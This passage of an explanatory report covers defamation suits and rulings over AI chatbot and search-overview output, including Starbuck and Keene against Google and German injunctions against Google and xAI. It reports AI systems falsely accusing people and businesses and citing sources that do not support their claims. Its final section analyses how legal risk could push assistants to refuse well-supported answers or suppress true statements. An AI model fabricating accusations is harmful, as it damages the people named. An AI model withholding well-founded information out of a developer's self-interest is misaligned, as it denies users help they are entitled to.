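Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He had previously sued Meta over a different AI and settled, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI products made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Some falsely linked him to sexual assaults, the riot at the US Capitol and a shooting, and he alleges that the AI invented sources to support its claims.

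On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case, but did not find Google liable. At this stage a Delaware judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true and ask whether the claimant could possibly succeed, rather than whether he probably will.

Google argued that Starbuck hadn't shown that anyone else received the statements. Starbuck alleged that two people had asked him about things they had learned from Google's AI, and that the AI's own output said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to rely on the output of an AI that, by his own account, kept making things up. Adams replied that the figure might be right and that the parties could investigate it later.

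Adams took the same approach to actual malice. Starbuck had complained on X in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The letters weren't attached to the complaint, but they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have corrected them. Starbuck also relied on an answer in which the AI supposedly admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called this theory sensational but wouldn't reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence.

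The chatbot's supposed admissions are poor evidence because a chatbot usually has no access to other people's conversations, and its account of its own design may be as unreliable as its account of Starbuck. The letters support the claim better because they could show that people at Google knew about the problem.

On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, applied and required him to show harm. Adams found Starbuck's claim of emotional distress sufficient under that law, and so did not need to choose between the two states' rules.

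Adams left the effect of Google's disclaimers to be decided later. The complaint didn't mention them, and Adams couldn't tell what they had said, how prominent they were or who had seen them. Adams distinguished Walters because the judge in that case had ruled after the parties gathered evidence. Delaware law doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement, so one user's scepticism might help Google less than it helped OpenAI in Georgia.

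Surviving a motion to dismiss says little about who will win. As Haynes Boone records, Walters survived one too, and then lost.

### Two more cases against Google

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois. He says its AI Overviews reported he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In January 2026 Google told a federal judge there that its disclaimers meant ordinary users wouldn't believe AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In September Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of Keene's case to continue and treated whether a disclaimer had appeared as a disputed fact. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed a new complaint on 14 October, alleging that false statements continued until late September although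 he had first complained in May 2025. He too has to prove actual malice.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says a Google AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that none of the sources the Overview cited contained this claim. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract because of it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company appears to have evidence of lost business and not to be a public figure.

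On 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent the Wolf River case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. Google received a letter on 14 March 2025 claiming $24.7 million in damages and had 30 days to act, but it waited until June. The ruling didn't address whether the Overview was defamatory.

### Two German rulings

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted a publishing house and its subsidiary an interim injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026). When a user typed the publisher's name, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting AI Overview began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious business practices, subscription traps and frequent name changes.

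The Overview had confused the publisher with other companies. Its main source was a law firm's warning about a different business, and none of the linked pages connected that business with the publisher. This false attribution was much like blaming group A for an attack that researchers had linked to group B.

German law gives search engines some protection when they only list other people's pages. The Munich judges held that this protection didn't cover the Overview because it was Google's own content. The Overview evaluated the pages in its own words and order, and it made claims that appeared in none of them. Google also controlled the algorithms. Vetrugno (2026) writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, on Oxford University's law blog, that the falsehood was ordinary but the court's theory of liability was not.

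Google argued that sensible users know they have to check AI answers and could have followed the links. The judges compared the Overview to a front-page headline. A publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that an Overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

The judges observed that the Overview itself gave no hint that its content might be unreliable. Further explanations were behind a three-dot symbol beside it. The judges didn't decide whether the outcome would have been different if the text had said that the link between the companies was uncertain, so it remains possible that a disclaimer could have helped.

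In the same ruling, the court considered a second Overview, which had said only that there were "indications" of scams. The judges treated this, and the claim that the publisher was "known for" dubious practices, as opinion. They accepted that a conclusion readers can recognise as a supposition is in principle an opinion. But they prohibited both statements, because the opinions depended on a connection between the companies that the court had to treat as untrue. They also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it wasn't any person's conviction.

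The injunction orders Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It doesn't award damages, and the publisher didn't have to prove fault. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*), so a higher court may take a different view.

A Hamburg court had already issued an interim injunction against xAI in September 2025, after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Like the Munich court, it treated the company as responsible for its chatbot's false statement.

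### What the courts haven't decided

The hospital answer about Calderwick differs from the answers in all these cases because the loader exists, researchers reported it in Calderwick's tests, and the answer explains how its conclusion could be wrong. Calderwick may be innocent even though every factual sentence in the answer is true. None of the rulings decides whether a developer is liable for a reasoned inference of this kind.

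Milkovich and the Munich ruling suggest that such an answer would be easier to defend than an invented fact, but only if its basis is true. Qian's tests showed that models sometimes report a background mention as a finding. If the researchers had only compared the loader with one of Calderwick's tools, the answer's basis would be false, and the hedge "about 72%" might help no more than the word "indications" did in the Munich case.

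In English law, the defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion, and probably nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic has an opinion about Calderwick. A judge could look for a belief within the company, ask only whether an honest person could have held the view, or decide that the defence doesn't apply to machines. Inforrm also considers it an open question in England who counts as the publisher of an AI's answer.

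Whether an AI's output can be defamatory at all is still unsettled in Delaware. Google assumed that it can, but only for the purposes of its motion, and Adams took no position. Google also didn't rely on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. According to the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue that the section doesn't protect text an AI generates, but none of these rulings tests that argument.

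It is also unclear how much a general disclaimer influences an ordinary user, and whether judges would read "72%" as an allegation of guilt or of suspicion. A developer might try to argue that the model's internal probability shows care, but a claimant could use the same number to argue that the system produced an accusation despite substantial doubt.

### Would liability make assistants too cautious?

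Developers object that liability for mistakes would make their products less useful. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that AI search tools will become cautious and stop naming businesses they might confuse with others. Cason's reasoning in Walters supports the objection, since no developer can yet guarantee that a model will never make a false statement.

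The scoring rule for naming shows why a developer might be more cautious than the public would want. Suppose that, counting the harm and benefit to everyone affected, an assistant should name a suspect when the name is more than 80% likely to be right. The developer gains very little from one right answer and might have to pay lawyers and damages for a wrong one. If a wrong answer hurts the developer 99 times as much as a right one helps it, it will want the assistant to name suspects only above 99%, and users won't get the well-supported names between 80% and 99%.

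Claimants reply that without liability they would have no remedy, and the Munich judges found this persuasive. The publisher couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, because none of them had made the false statement. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a falsehood that took some work to detect. The judges also noted that Google had offered no evidence for its claim that liability would make AI in search impossible.

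A duty to act after a complaint would partly address both sides' concerns. Developers wouldn't have to pay for errors they had no way of knowing about, and claimants would have a way to stop an error from spreading. The Munich judges mentioned this possibility but didn't need to decide it, because the publisher had complained and Google hadn't checked the Overview against its sources. Starbuck and Keene say they complained too. Such a duty would usually come too late to help someone in Christi Hill's position.

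Legal risk could also lead developers to suppress true statements. Blocking a name is quicker than checking a complaint, so a company with good lawyers might get an assistant to stop discussing its real misconduct by threatening to sue. The FSB can't use the same threat. An assistant that responded only to legal risk might therefore name the FSB on one weak clue and refuse to discuss Calderwick even after a court had convicted it.
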